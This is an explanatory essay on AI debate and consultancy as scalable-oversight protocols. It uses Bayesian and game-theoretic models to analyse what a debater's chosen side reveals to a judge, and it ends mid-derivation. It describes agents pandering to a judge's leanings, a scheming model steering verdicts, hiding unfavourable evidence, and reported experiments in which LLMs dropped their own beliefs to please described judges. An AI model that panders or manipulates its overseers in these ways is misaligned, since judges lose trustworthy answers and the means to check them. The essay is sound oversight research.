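# What an AI debater's choice of side tells the judge: an analysis with disclosure and persuasion games

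## Debate, consultancy and who picks the side

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a reliable answer from an AI model that knows more than whoever checks its answer. The model argues for one of two answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which to accept. In debate, but not in consultancy, a second model argues for the other answer. In some versions the model is assigned an answer to defend, usually at random, and in others it picks one. When a well-informed model picks its side, the choice can itself be evidence about which answer is right. Whether it is evidence, and how strong, depends on how the model picks and what it stands to gain.

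Both procedures belong to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that may outperform them at the supervised task. The field is still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using such a protocol in production. But the situation these protocols model is common. A person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, and in everyday use nobody assigns the model its answer.

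### Why a judge would need help

People can train a model by demonstration when they can do the task themselves, and by approval when they can only recognise a good result, such as a simulated robot's backflip. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses cases beyond both methods, where an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to spot. A second model could point out the flaw, but the judge may not be able to tell whether that criticism is sound, and the same problem can recur with each further criticism. The paper proposes that two equally strong agents continue this exchange until they reach a point simple enough for the judge to settle. The proposal relies on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an idealised version, where the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle every problem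 in the complexity class PSPACE. The same judge checking a single answer with no opponent can settle only problems in NP, a class that PSPACE contains and probably far exceeds.

A stronger model may compute more than its judge, or it may know more. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from having learned facts about the universe that people have not. Many experiments also give the debaters more knowledge than the judge, by showing them a text that the judge can't see. A judge facing an agent with private knowledge has two pieces of evidence, what the agent says and which answer it argues for.

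### One question, four protocols

A glass of water has an ice cube floating in it, with a large air bubble trapped inside the ice. When the ice melts, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used puzzles like this one in their debate research at OpenAI in late 2019 (*Writeup*), because their debaters understood them well and their judges found them very confusing. Here the puzzle serves as a running example with only two possible answers, "stays the same" and "rises".

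The water level stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air in it weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. In a version with an iceberg, a dishonest debater made a decent-sounding case that the level rises, arguing that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, which spills over. The flaw is that "iceberg" means the ice together with its air in one step of the argument and the ice alone in the next.

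In consultancy, one agent, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenter assigns, which is "rises" half the time. The judge may ask questions before deciding. Open consultancy is the same except that the consultant picks the answer. In debate, two agents argue before the judge, one for "stays the same" and one for "rises", and the experimenter assigns the sides. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, picks its answer, and its opponent has to argue for the other.

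These definitions follow *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which calls consultancy and debate assigned-role protocols and their open versions open-role protocols. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) had earlier proposed letting the consultant choose its side, but used the judge's opinion only as a reward during training. To answer a new question, Roger would ask the trained consultant which side it would defend and take that side as the final answer, without a judge.

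In open debate, both answers have an advocate whichever one the protagonist prefers, so the judge learns nothing from the presence of a debater for "rises". The protagonist's choice of side informs the judge only if the judge knows which debater is the protagonist. Otherwise, the judge is no better off than in an ordinary debate.

### From stated answers to assigned ones

The original debate game, proposed by Irving and colleagues, did not assign sides. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and then the judge names a winner. The agents may give the same answer. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues explain that they wanted a game in which no adversary is rewarded for fooling the judge and training does not set out to teach deception. The game is still zero-sum, so agents who agree still compete over which of them has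 said the most useful true thing. After training, the debate is optional, and a user can simply read the agent's stated answer.

Yet the experiments in the same paper fix the sides. Two agents see a handwritten digit that the judge cannot see. One claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing single pixels, which neither can fake. With six pixels, the judge, a small image classifier, sided with the honest agent 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% accuracy when the six pixels were chosen at random. Irving and colleagues assigned one agent to lie to make the test hard. If the honest agent beats any liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent that learns to win should learn to be honest. In a version where people argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, the reason was more mundane. People may prefer to be honest, and the experiment tests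 very little if nobody lies.

Later experiments still assigned one debater to defend a wrong answer. Barnes and colleagues had one debater defend the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave human debaters opposite answers to a question about a short story that the judge had not read. They introduced consultancy as the comparison, with a consultant who had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. They intended this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which people who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got the same even split by running every consultancy twice, once for each answer. In a footnote on the word "debate", they say that they took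 inspiration from the 2018 game but implemented it differently.

There is a sensible reason to assign sides in a debate. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, observes that people often set up a debate between parties with no prior tie to either side, because they expect whoever is given the correct side to generally have more and better arguments. The judge then relies only on the arguments to decide which side is right.

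A researcher who had run experiments of this kind gave another reason in the comments under Roger's post. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when it picks its own answer. A judge who always agrees with it scores 90% without supervising anything. In a debate between two assigned sides with an even split, any accuracy above one half has to come from the arguments or from what the judge already knew. The deference accuracy is the accuracy a judge gets by always adopting the side the agent chose. It is the baseline for an open-role protocol, because a judge who scores below it would have done better by always agreeing with the agent.

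Recent studies have again let models choose their side. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people facing open consultancy, either alone or with an added intervention. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes and defends its own solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic either agrees or disagrees with it. This setup is closer to the 2018 game than open debate is, because the critic does not have to oppose the solution. It also makes the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer, because a consultant that must defend an answer it would never endorse is an artificially weak baseline.

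### What a side is worth to the judge

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, separates what the judge learns from the side and what the judge learns from the argument. Write $S$ for the case where "stays the same" is right and $R$ for the case where "rises" is right. Suppose the consultant takes the side "stays the same", an event written $s$, and gives an argument $m$. Then

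$$\frac{P(S\mid s,m)}{P(R\mid s,m)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(R)}\times\frac{P(s\mid S)}{P(s\mid R)}\times\frac{P(m\mid s,S)}{P(m\mid s,R)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio of the side, times the likelihood ratio of the argument given that side and the rule that selected it.

The likelihood ratio of a side is the probability that the agent defends an answer when that answer is right, divided by the probability that it defends the same answer when that answer is wrong. If a coin decides the side, the consultant defends "stays the same" half the time in either case, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the side gives the judge no evidence. If the consultant chooses the side itself and chooses correctly with probability $q$, whichever answer is right, it defends "stays the same" with probability $q$ when that is right and $1-q$ when it is wrong. The ratio is then $q/(1-q)$.

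Kenton and colleagues report that the model that chose a side was right on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions with no hidden text (including mathematics, logic and general knowledge), and 71% of questions that involve images.

| Questions | $q$ | Likelihood ratio of the side | Chance the side is right, if the judge began at 50% | Chance the side is right, if the judge began at 20% |
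|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 0.88 | 7.3 | 88% | 65% |
| No hidden text | 0.84 | 5.3 | 84% | 57% |
| With images | 0.71 | 2.4 | 71% | 38% |

A judge who began undecided and has heard no argument ends up giving the agent's chosen side a probability of exactly $q$, which is again the deference accuracy. A judge who gave "stays the same" only a 20% chance should think it more likely than not just from seeing the agent choose it when the agent is right 88% of the time, but not when the agent is right 71% of the time.

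A consultant's argument can also count against the side it defends. Suppose the consultant defends "stays the same" but dodges every question about the air bubble, and consultants on the wrong side dodge like this three times as often as consultants on the right side. If a coin flip chose the side, an undecided judge should now put 25% on "stays the same" and reject it. If an agent with $q = 0.88$ chose the side, the odds in its favour are 7.3 divided by 3, or about 2.4 to 1, and the judge should accept the answer despite the dodging. An undecided judge should overrule the agent only when the argument counts against its side by a factor of more than $q/(1-q)$.

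That comparison assumed that dodging is equally strong evidence under both rules, which may well be false. An agent that picks its own side will tend to choose the wrong side when the wrong answer looks good to it, so it may have plenty of arguments for it. A coin flip also makes agents defend wrong answers that are plainly hopeless. So a judge who has learned from assigned-role transcripts how much a weak argument counts against a side cannot use the same weight for open roles.

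In general, what evidence reveals depends on the rule used to select it. *Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, illustrates this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who is condemned, and the jailer truthfully says "c". To know what this reveals, a has to know how the jailer chooses when both b and c are condemned. If he chooses at random, a's chance of survival has not changed. But if a knows that the jailer avoids saying "c" whenever he can, then "c" means that b will live and a will die.

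Because $q$ is an average, an agent's choice of one side may be stronger evidence than its choice of the other. An agent that favors dramatic answers might pick "rises" 95% of the time when that is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If each answer is right half the time, this agent is right on 77.5% of questions. Its choice of "rises" has a ratio of only 2.4 and its choice of "stays the same" has a ratio of 12, whereas the average would suggest a ratio of 3.4 for either side.

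Kenton and colleagues generated no new conversations for the open protocols. They asked the model the question directly, counted its answer as its choice, and then selected the existing assigned-role runs in which the model defended that answer. So 88% is how often the model is right when asked directly. A model that picks a side in order to persuade a judge might pick differently.

### What the agent is after

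Economists would call this a game with private information. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not acts or speaks, the receiver observes this and responds, and the response matters to both. Here the sender is the agent, its private information is what it knows about the right answer, and the receiver is the judge, whose response is the verdict. Wolitzky (2024) gives the usual definition of an equilibrium in such games in *Lecture 3* of an MIT course on game theory. The sender does as well as it can given how the receiver will respond, and the receiver does as well as it can given its beliefs, which follow by Bayes' rule from how senders behave. In equilibrium, then, the judge's reading of a choice must match how agents choose.

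Suppose a judge treats every choice as evidence of 7.3 to 1, and the agent wants people to believe that the level rises. It picks "rises" every time. It is then as likely to pick "rises" when that is wrong as when it is right, the true ratio is 1, and the judge's reading is mistaken, so this is no equilibrium. A judge who understood the agent would give its choice no weight. (What such a judge should think if the agent one day picked "stays the same" is less clear. Bayes' rule does not settle what to believe after a move that no sender ever makes, which is one reason why these games often have many equilibria.)

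The likelihood ratio of a side can therefore change with the agent's payoff, even when the model stays the same.

Under an agreement payoff, the agent earns its reward when the judge adopts its side, whichever side that is. Roger trains the expert this way, rewarding it with the probability that the judge gives to the side it picked. In the ice example, such an agent defends "stays the same" if it can more easily persuade this judge of that answer, and "rises" if not. The truth affects its choice only to the extent that it affects which answer is easier to defend to the judge.

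The agent may instead want the judge to reach a fixed verdict, such as "rises", whatever the facts are. This is one form of the worry about a scheming model, which would use its knowledge to steer the judge for its own ends. Economists call such motives transparent. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) describes the pure case, in which learning the truth does not change what the sender expects to gain.

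An agent with a truth payoff gains when the judge reaches the right answer. If the judge will listen, the agent's incentive is to pick the answer it believes, and $q$ is then how often its beliefs are correct. The choices that Kenton and colleagues recorded come closest to this case, because they are answers to a plain question from a model trained, among other aims, to be honest.

Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. When the side is assigned, wanting the judge's agreement is the same as wanting one particular verdict. The two goals can differ when the agent chooses its side. Suppose the agent knows that the level stays the same, but the judge is nearly sure that it rises. If the agent wants the judge to be right, it will defend "stays the same" and try to change the judge's mind, but if it only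 wants agreement, it may have a better chance by defending "rises".

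## Choosing a side when claims cannot be checked

An agent can say that the water level rises as easily as it can say that the level stays the same. A judge who can't follow the physics has no way to tell which claim is false, and the agent pays nothing for making either one. Economists call such claims cheap talk. The agent's arguments are cheap talk too, unless they include something the judge can check, such as a quotation from a text. (Real speakers may have less freedom than this. Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, model persuaders who lie whenever it helps them but whose lies have to keep some connection to the truth.)

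Cheap talk can still carry information, depending on what the speaker wants. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture describes the two extremes. If a firm asks job applicants how good they are, they all say they are good, and the firm learns nothing. If the speaker and listener want exactly the same outcome, the speaker has no reason to lie.

### Partly shared interests

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens between those extremes. A sender learns a number and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard example, the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver's action is to guess it. The receiver wants the guess to be exact, the sender wants it to be 0.1 too high, and each loses the square of the distance between the guess and their own ideal guess.

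The receiver cannot trust exact reports, because the sender would add 0.1 to every number. But the sender can credibly report whether the number is below or above 0.3. The receiver then guesses the middle of the reported interval, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A sender who sees exactly 0.3 wants a guess of 0.4, which is equally far from the two guesses. A sender who sees a smaller number prefers 0.15, and one who sees a larger number prefers 0.65, so neither gains by lying. For a sender with bias $b$, the boundary between the two intervals is $1/2-2b$. With a bias of 0.05 the sender can credibly distinguish three intervals, and with a bias of 0.25 or more it can't convey anything.

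Crawford and Sobel proved that communication in their model always takes this form, with the sender reporting only which interval the number lies in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two parties' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, fixed errors in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct. According to lecture slides from Columbia University, each such game has a maximum number of intervals, and an equilibrium exists for that number and every smaller one. With a single interval, the receiver ignores the sender, who then has no reason to say anything useful.

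When a question has two answers, the agent cannot be vague in this way because it has to pick one. Talk works in Crawford and Sobel's model because a sender who sees 0.2 and a sender who sees 0.8 want different guesses, so they are willing to send different messages. Under an agreement payoff, by contrast, an agent who knows that the level rises and an agent who knows that it stays the same both want only for the judge to agree with them.

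### An agent that only wants agreement

A judge choosing between answers A and B starts out 80% sure of A. An agent who knows which answer is right picks a side, earning 1 if the judge adopts that side and 0 otherwise. The judge adopts A with probability $\alpha_A$ after the agent picks A, and adopts B with probability $\alpha_B$ after the agent picks B. These probabilities are also the agent's expected payoffs, and they are the same whichever answer is right. If they differ, the agent always picks the side with the higher probability, so its choice can carry information only if $\alpha_A = \alpha_B$.

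A judge who trusts the agent completely meets this condition. The agent picks the right answer and the judge adopts it. This is an equilibrium because neither can gain by doing anything else, and the judge is right every time. But the agent would also have earned 1 by picking the wrong answer, so the equilibrium relies on an indifferent agent choosing to be honest.

In another equilibrium, the agent always picks A and the judge always adopts A. If the agent picked B, the judge would treat this as a mistake and still adopt A, so the agent strictly prefers to pick A. Its choice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the judge no information. But if the judge's 80% credence in A is well calibrated, the agent's side is right 80% of the time. Deference accuracy can therefore be fairly high even when the agent only repeats what the judge already believed.

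There is a whole range of equilibria between these two. When B is right, let the agent pick A with probability $x$. The judge should still adopt whichever side the agent picks, because the agent never picks B unless B is right, and A is right at least 80% of the time when the agent picks it. The judge's accuracy is then $1-0.2x$, which can be anything from 80% to 100%. The agent earns 1 in every case, so a training process that rewards it only for agreement would have no reason to move it towards the honest end. (There is even an equilibrium in which the agent always defends the wrong answer, the judge always adopts the opposite one, and the agent earns nothing whatever it does.)

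Even a small reward for wrong answers breaks this indifference. Suppose the agent earns 1 when the judge adopts its side, plus 0.01 if the adopted answer is wrong. If the judge always trusts the agent, it earns 1 for picking the right answer and 1.01 for picking the wrong one, so it always picks the wrong one. A judge who understands this cannot keep trusting it. The equilibrium in which everyone settles on A survives, because an agent that picked B would lose 1 unit of reward.

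A slight preference for the truth has the opposite effect with a trusting judge, because it gives the agent a reason to be honest. It does much less when the judge already favours one answer. If the agent believes B and gains $h$ from defending the answer it believes, it will defend B only when $\alpha_B+h$ is at least $\alpha_A$. Against a judge who always adopts A, $h$ must be at least 1, so the agent has to care about honesty at least as much as winning. In general, when the judge favours the answer a model doesn't believe, the model will be honest only if its inclination to be honest is at least as large as the difference in how readily the judge accepts the two sides.

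### When the agent is sometimes wrong

So far the agent has known the right answer. If it picks correctly only with probability $q$, a sensible judge may not follow its choice even when it is honest. Consider a judge who starts at 20% on B. With $q=0.88$, as on Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text questions, the judge adopts B when the agent picks it, and honest choice remains an equilibrium. With $q=0.71$, as on their questions with images, the judge adopts A even when the agent picks B. An agent that wants agreement then gains nothing by picking B, so it picks A whatever it believes. In general, honest choice is an equilibrium only if $q$ is at least the judge's initial confidence in the answer it favours.

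Mixed motives can have the same effect as mistakes. If 75% of agents break ties in favour of the truth and 25% break them against it, a judge who cannot tell them apart should treat the choice as if $q$ were 0.75. That is too low to overturn an 80% prior, so the judge rejects B, and even the agents who slightly prefer the truth start picking A.

A graded reward like Roger's, which rises with the judge's confidence in the agent's side, makes the problem worse. Suppose again that $q=0.88$, and that the judge correctly believes the agent is honest. If the agent picks A, the judge's confidence in A rises to 97%, but if it picks B, confidence in B rises only to 65%. An agent maximizing this reward therefore picks A even when it believes B. If the agent is equally accurate whichever answer is right, honest choice is an equilibrium under this kind of reward only when the judge starts with exactly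 50% confidence in each answer or the agent never makes a mistake.

### A judge who relies on its own judgment

The judge in these examples learned everything from the agent. Suppose instead that the judge can work on the question on its own, and that it gives no weight to the agent's choice of side, perhaps because it does not know the agent had a choice. It starts with probability $p > 1/2$ that A is right. It then receives a private signal, such as a hunch or a rough calculation, that points to the right answer with probability $g$. The agent knows $p$ and $g$ but picks its side without knowing which way the signal will point.

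After a signal for B, the judge's odds in favour of B are

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{g}{1-g}$$

These odds are better than even only when $g$ is greater than $p$. If $g$ is smaller, the judge adopts A whatever the signal is, so an agent that wants the judge to agree with it always picks A. If $g$ is larger, the judge follows the signal. The agent expects the judge to reach the right answer with probability $g$, so this time it strictly prefers to pick the right answer.

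| | $p=0.8$, $g=0.7$ | $p=0.8$, $g=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for A after a signal for B | 63% | 31% |
| Judge's verdict | always A | whatever the signal favours |
| Agent's choice | always A | always the right answer |
| Accuracy of the judge's verdict | 80% | 90% |
| Deference accuracy | 80% | 100% |

With $g=0.7$ the agent panders, meaning it chooses the side the judge already leans towards, whatever the truth. It does this even though the judge has some ability to work out the answer. A judge who is 80% sure that the level rises, and whose calculation is right only 70% of the time, will see the agent defend "rises" and may take that as confirmation.

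The threshold is higher under Roger's graded reward. With $p=0.8$ and $g=0.8$, an agent that knows B is right expects the judge's final probability for B to average 41%, so picking A gives it a higher expected reward. The agent defends B only when $g$ reaches about 0.85.

With $g=0.9$, the judge's verdict is right 90% of the time, while the agent's choice of side, which the judge ignores, is right every time. The judge would do better by deferring to the agent if the agent kept choosing the same way, but the agent strictly prefers the right answer only because the judge's own signal will probably support it. Once the judge adopts whatever the agent picks, the agent is indifferent again, and a preference of 0.01 for wrong answers is enough to make it pick them. The agent's choice is therefore reliable only while the agent expects the judge to use its own signal, and the judge will be tempted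 to defer instead unless something binds it to that signal.

A bystander who sees the agent's choice does not face this difficulty, as long as the agent is only trying to win over the judge. An agent that panders gives strong evidence when it goes against the judge's lean. Suppose $p$ is 0.8 on every question, and $g$ is 0.7 on half of the questions and 0.9 on the other half, but the bystander cannot tell which are which. When A is right, the agent always picks A. When B is right, it picks A half the time. Seeing it pick A should therefore raise the bystander's probability for A from 80% to only 89%, while seeing it pick B should make the bystander certain that B is right.

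### Recommending the option that looks better

The same effect can make an adviser's pandering useful to the decision-maker. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an agent who recommends one of several projects to a decision-maker. The agent knows what each project is worth, and the two agree about which project is best. They disagree only about the outside option of choosing none, which is worth $b_0$ to the decision-maker and nothing to the agent. A company board deciding whether to fund a chief executive's proposals is in roughly the decision-maker's position.

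In Che and colleagues' example, project one is worth either 1 or 7 and project two is worth either 4 or 6, with all four combinations equally likely. Project two is worth more on average, 5 against 4. But an agent that honestly recommends the better project will choose project one only when it is worth 7. The agent recommends project two whenever project one is worth 1, so project two is still worth 5 on average when recommended. Che and colleagues call project one "conditionally better-looking" because an honest recommendation of it implies a higher value than an honest recommendation of project two.

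Honest recommendations work if the outside option is worth at most 5, because the board then accepts either project. If the outside option is worth 5.25, a board that expected honesty would accept a recommendation of project one but reject a recommendation of project two. An agent who saw that project one was worth 1 and project two was worth 6 would then recommend project one, since the agent prefers a project worth 1 to no project. The board therefore can't expect the agent to be honest.

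Some communication survives if the agent panders only part of the time. When the values are 1 and 4, the agent recommends project one, the worse project, with probability 0.4. The rest of the time, and at all other values, it recommends the better project. A recommendation of project two now comes more often from cases where that project is worth 6, so the project's average value when recommended rises from 5 to exactly 5.25. The board is then willing to fund project two and does so a quarter of the time it is recommended, while it always funds project one when the agent recommends it. At values of 1 and 4, the agent is willing to randomise because a certain 1 and a one-in-four chance of 4 have the same expected value. At 1 and 6, it prefers the one-in-four chance of 6 and recommends project two.

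The better the outside option, the more the agent has to pander. As the option's value rises from 5 to 5.5, the board's expected payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. Above 5.5, the board rejects every recommendation. Che and colleagues prove a similar result for two projects whose values vary continuously, under a condition on how those values are distributed. As the outside option improves, the agent goes from recommending honestly to pandering, and panders more until its recommendations can no longer influence the board.

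A judge, whether AI or human, has an outside option if it can reject both answers and send the question to an expert. By analogy with the board, cheaper experts could then make the agent's choices less honest. The agent in this model is better motivated than one that wants only agreement, because it weighs the chance of acceptance against the value of what the judge accepts. Che and colleagues say that their analysis depends on this trade-off. The trade-off sometimes leads their agent to recommend the less acceptable project, which an agent rewarded only for agreement never does.

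The two-answer example is closer to a 1996 model by Brandenburger and Polak, which Che and colleagues discuss as a forerunner. In that model, a manager who cares about the company's short-run share price distorts an investment decision towards the option investors already think more likely to succeed. When the options differ in more general ways, the distortion need not favour the option thought more likely at first. For example, the earlier agent that favours dramatic answers picks "rises" 95% of the time when that is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If a judge starts at 55% for "rises", that answer is 74% likely to be right after the agent picks it, while "stays the same" is 91% likely to be right after the agent picks that. A judge who required 80% confidence would accept only the answer it had originally thought less likely, and an agent that wanted acceptance would learn to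 pick that answer.

### Whether language models pander

The analysis so far assumes that a debater works out what the judge will accept and chooses its side accordingly. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether language models do this. They used questions without an agreed right answer and compared the side each model chose to defend with the opinion it gave when it had nobody to persuade.

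Carro and colleagues began with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral dilemmas and similar scenarios and 50 were contested matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered each question five times, taking a side in at most 50 words, and the researchers counted its most frequent answer as its belief. The models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same question again. The researchers then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

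Before each consultancy and each sequential debate, in which the debaters speak in turn, Carro and colleagues asked a model to choose its side. The instructions told the model that its goal was to convince the judge and win. This describes an agreement payoff, though nobody trained the models on it. The instructions also included a description of the judge, which the researchers wrote by hand to conflict with the model's belief. In one example, the model put doing one's duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person inclined towards vigilante justice. The researchers later asked the model to choose a side again without describing the judge.

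The models often abandoned their stated belief and chose the side the judge would like when they were given a description of a hostile judge, but rarely when they were given no description. The difference was significant in both protocols ($p<0.0001$ in a test for paired outcomes). Having an opponent had no consistent effect on pandering. With the description, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate. Without it, the models switched about as often in both protocols, except for GPT-4o, which switched slightly more in debate.

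Kenton and colleagues asked their model a plain question, which left open whether a model that is trying to persuade would choose differently. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the aim of persuading changed the choice very little by itself, but information about the judge did change it. This fits the theory, because an agent cannot pander if it does not know which way the judge leans. Another possible explanation is that a model given no description of the judge imagines one who shares its opinions, and so expects to win with the side it believes.

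The descriptions were unusually strong cues, though, and they appeared in the same sentence that asked the model to choose. A real judge's leanings might show only in a few questions or choices of words, and the experiment does not show how strongly a model would respond to such hints. Each model also switched more in one protocol than in the other, so each sometimes kept to its belief in front of a judge who opposed it, which a model that sought only agreement should never do.

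The debaters and consultants chose their sides for a judge described to them, such as a vindictive vigilante, and addressed their arguments to that judge. But Carro and colleagues took the verdicts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they gave no persona and told to be objective. The verdicts therefore can't show whether pandering helps a model win. If anything, it probably reduced the models' wins here.

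In the 1,160 consultancies run by Carro and colleagues, every model argued both sides of every question, once for the side it had selected and once for the other side, which it was assigned. Consultants won more often with sides that matched their beliefs, whether those sides were selected or assigned. The effect was strongest for o3 and weaker, but still visible, for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In simultaneous debates, in which both debaters write each round without seeing the other's new argument, all four models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed.

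Comparing selected sides with assigned ones is harder. When a model selected the side it believed, its assigned session went against its belief, and when it selected the other side, its assigned session matched its belief. The models' choices therefore determined how many sessions fall into each group and on which questions. Carro and colleagues leave open how choosing a side affects the chance of winning. Their sequential debates cannot settle the question, because the model that had chosen its side always spoke first and the judge tended to favour the second speaker.

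Models may not argue better for what they believe. Carro and colleagues also had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that another model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not hold may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people.

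A simpler explanation for the wins is that the judge already agreed with the models. Across the eight consultancies on a question, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached the same verdict 77.7% of the time on average, although half of the consultants argued for each side. The figures were 85.9% in the sequential debates and 84.5% in the simultaneous ones. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs mattered a good deal. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that models acting as judges scored a bare assertion that matched their training higher than a well-made argument against it, even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric. If all these models learned similar opinions, the judge will often favour the side a consultant believes, and the consultant can win with that side without arguing any better.

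The experiment cannot give a likelihood ratio for the models' choices because the questions have no right answers. A switch shows that the chosen side no longer reflected the model's own view. On a question of fact, that would make the choice uninformative. But a model may give up an opinion about a moral dilemma more readily than it would deny a fact it knows, such as what happens to the water when the ice melts.

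## Choosing a side when evidence can be checked

An agent that defends "stays the same" might support its answer with a short derivation that the judge can follow line by line, or suggest a test that the judge can run with a glass and a marker pen. Economists call evidence verifiable when its holder can withhold it but cannot forge it. The pixels in Irving and colleagues' digit game were verifiable. An agent on the wrong side may not have the same evidence to show as an agent on the right side, so a judge can learn from both what an agent shows and what it leaves out.

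### Why hiding bad evidence can fail

Film studios usually show a film to critics before it opens, but sometimes they withhold it. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) use this practice in *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* to illustrate why hiding evidence should not work. Suppose a film's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The studio knows the quality, reviews would reveal it exactly, and the studio earns more when audiences expect a better film.

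If studios hide every film below 50, audiences who know this expect an unreviewed film to have a quality of 25. Studios with hidden films above 25 would then do better to show them to critics. But once those films have reviews, the hidden ones average only 12.5, and studios with films between 12.5 and 25 want reviews too. Each round removes the best films from the hidden group and lowers what audiences expect of the rest. Eventually, every studio with a film better than 0 shows it to critics. Economists call this process unraveling, and it happens even though studios with below-average films would all be better off if no film had reviews.

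Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who has several facts about a product. The salesman can report a fact, hide it or describe it vaguely, but he cannot lie. Since he can always reveal everything, he never chooses a report that makes the buyer think less of the product than the full facts would. The buyer's estimates must be right on average, given how the salesman reports. If some reports made the buyer overrate a product, others would have to make the buyer underrate one, and no salesman would choose those. So the buyer ends up with the same estimate as if the salesman had revealed everything, even when the report is vague. For example, if a salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer will infer that it does not exceed it by much.

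Milgrom acknowledges that Sanford Grossman had made essentially the same argument in a 1980 working paper on warranties. Economists usually credit both, citing the articles each published in 1981.

### When some evidence stays hidden

Unraveling requires the audience to know that the studio has evidence to show. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) studied a sender who may have no evidence. They found, as Gao (2022) summarises in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, that a sender who has evidence reveals it only if it is good enough. Otherwise the sender stays silent, and the audience can't tell whether the sender has evidence.

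Suppose that half of all films go unreviewed for reasons unrelated to quality, and that audiences cannot tell which ones. Studios that can choose will hide from critics every film with a quality below about 41, and audiences will expect a quality of about 41 from any unreviewed film. If only 10% of films go unreviewed for such reasons, the cutoff falls to 24. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, prove that the equilibrium cutoff in such games is the one that minimizes the quality expected when nothing is disclosed.

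Revealing evidence also has to be free. If letting the critics in cost a studio as much as it would lose from a 10-point drop in expected quality, studios would hide every film below 20. Kartik and colleagues give the examples of a firm that has to pay lawyers to sort through its documents and a drinks maker whose list of ingredients would give away a secret recipe. A debater with a tight word limit has a similar problem, because each piece of evidence leaves less room for anything else.

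The audience has to be sceptical as well. If half assumed that every unreviewed film was average and the other half reasoned correctly, studios that cared about the average expectation would hide films below 33. Milgrom's game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman says nothing useful. Milgrom rules this out by requiring the buyer to act sensibly after any report, even an unexpected one.

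Finally, the audience has to know what the sender wants it to believe. A studio always wants people to expect a better film, so a missing review counts against the film. A judge who doesn't know what an agent wants can't tell what kind of evidence it would hide. Assigning the agent a side makes its aim clear, at least if it wants to win. When the agent picks its own side, the judge has to consider which evidence would have led the agent to pick the other one.

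### A side with no proof behind it

Suppose an agent can sometimes prove the right answer but can never prove the wrong one. A proof then settles the question for the judge, regardless of who chose the side or why. The choice of side can inform the judge only when the agent offers no proof.

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right at the start. A proof of the right answer exists with probability $h$, whichever answer is right, and the agent has the proof whenever it exists. The judge knows all this, and the agent wants the judge to accept its side.

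If the experimenter assigns the agent to A, it shows a proof of A when it has one. If B is right, it shows nothing, even if it holds a proof of B. So the judge sees no proof with probability $1-h$ when A is right, and with certainty when B is right. By Bayes' rule,

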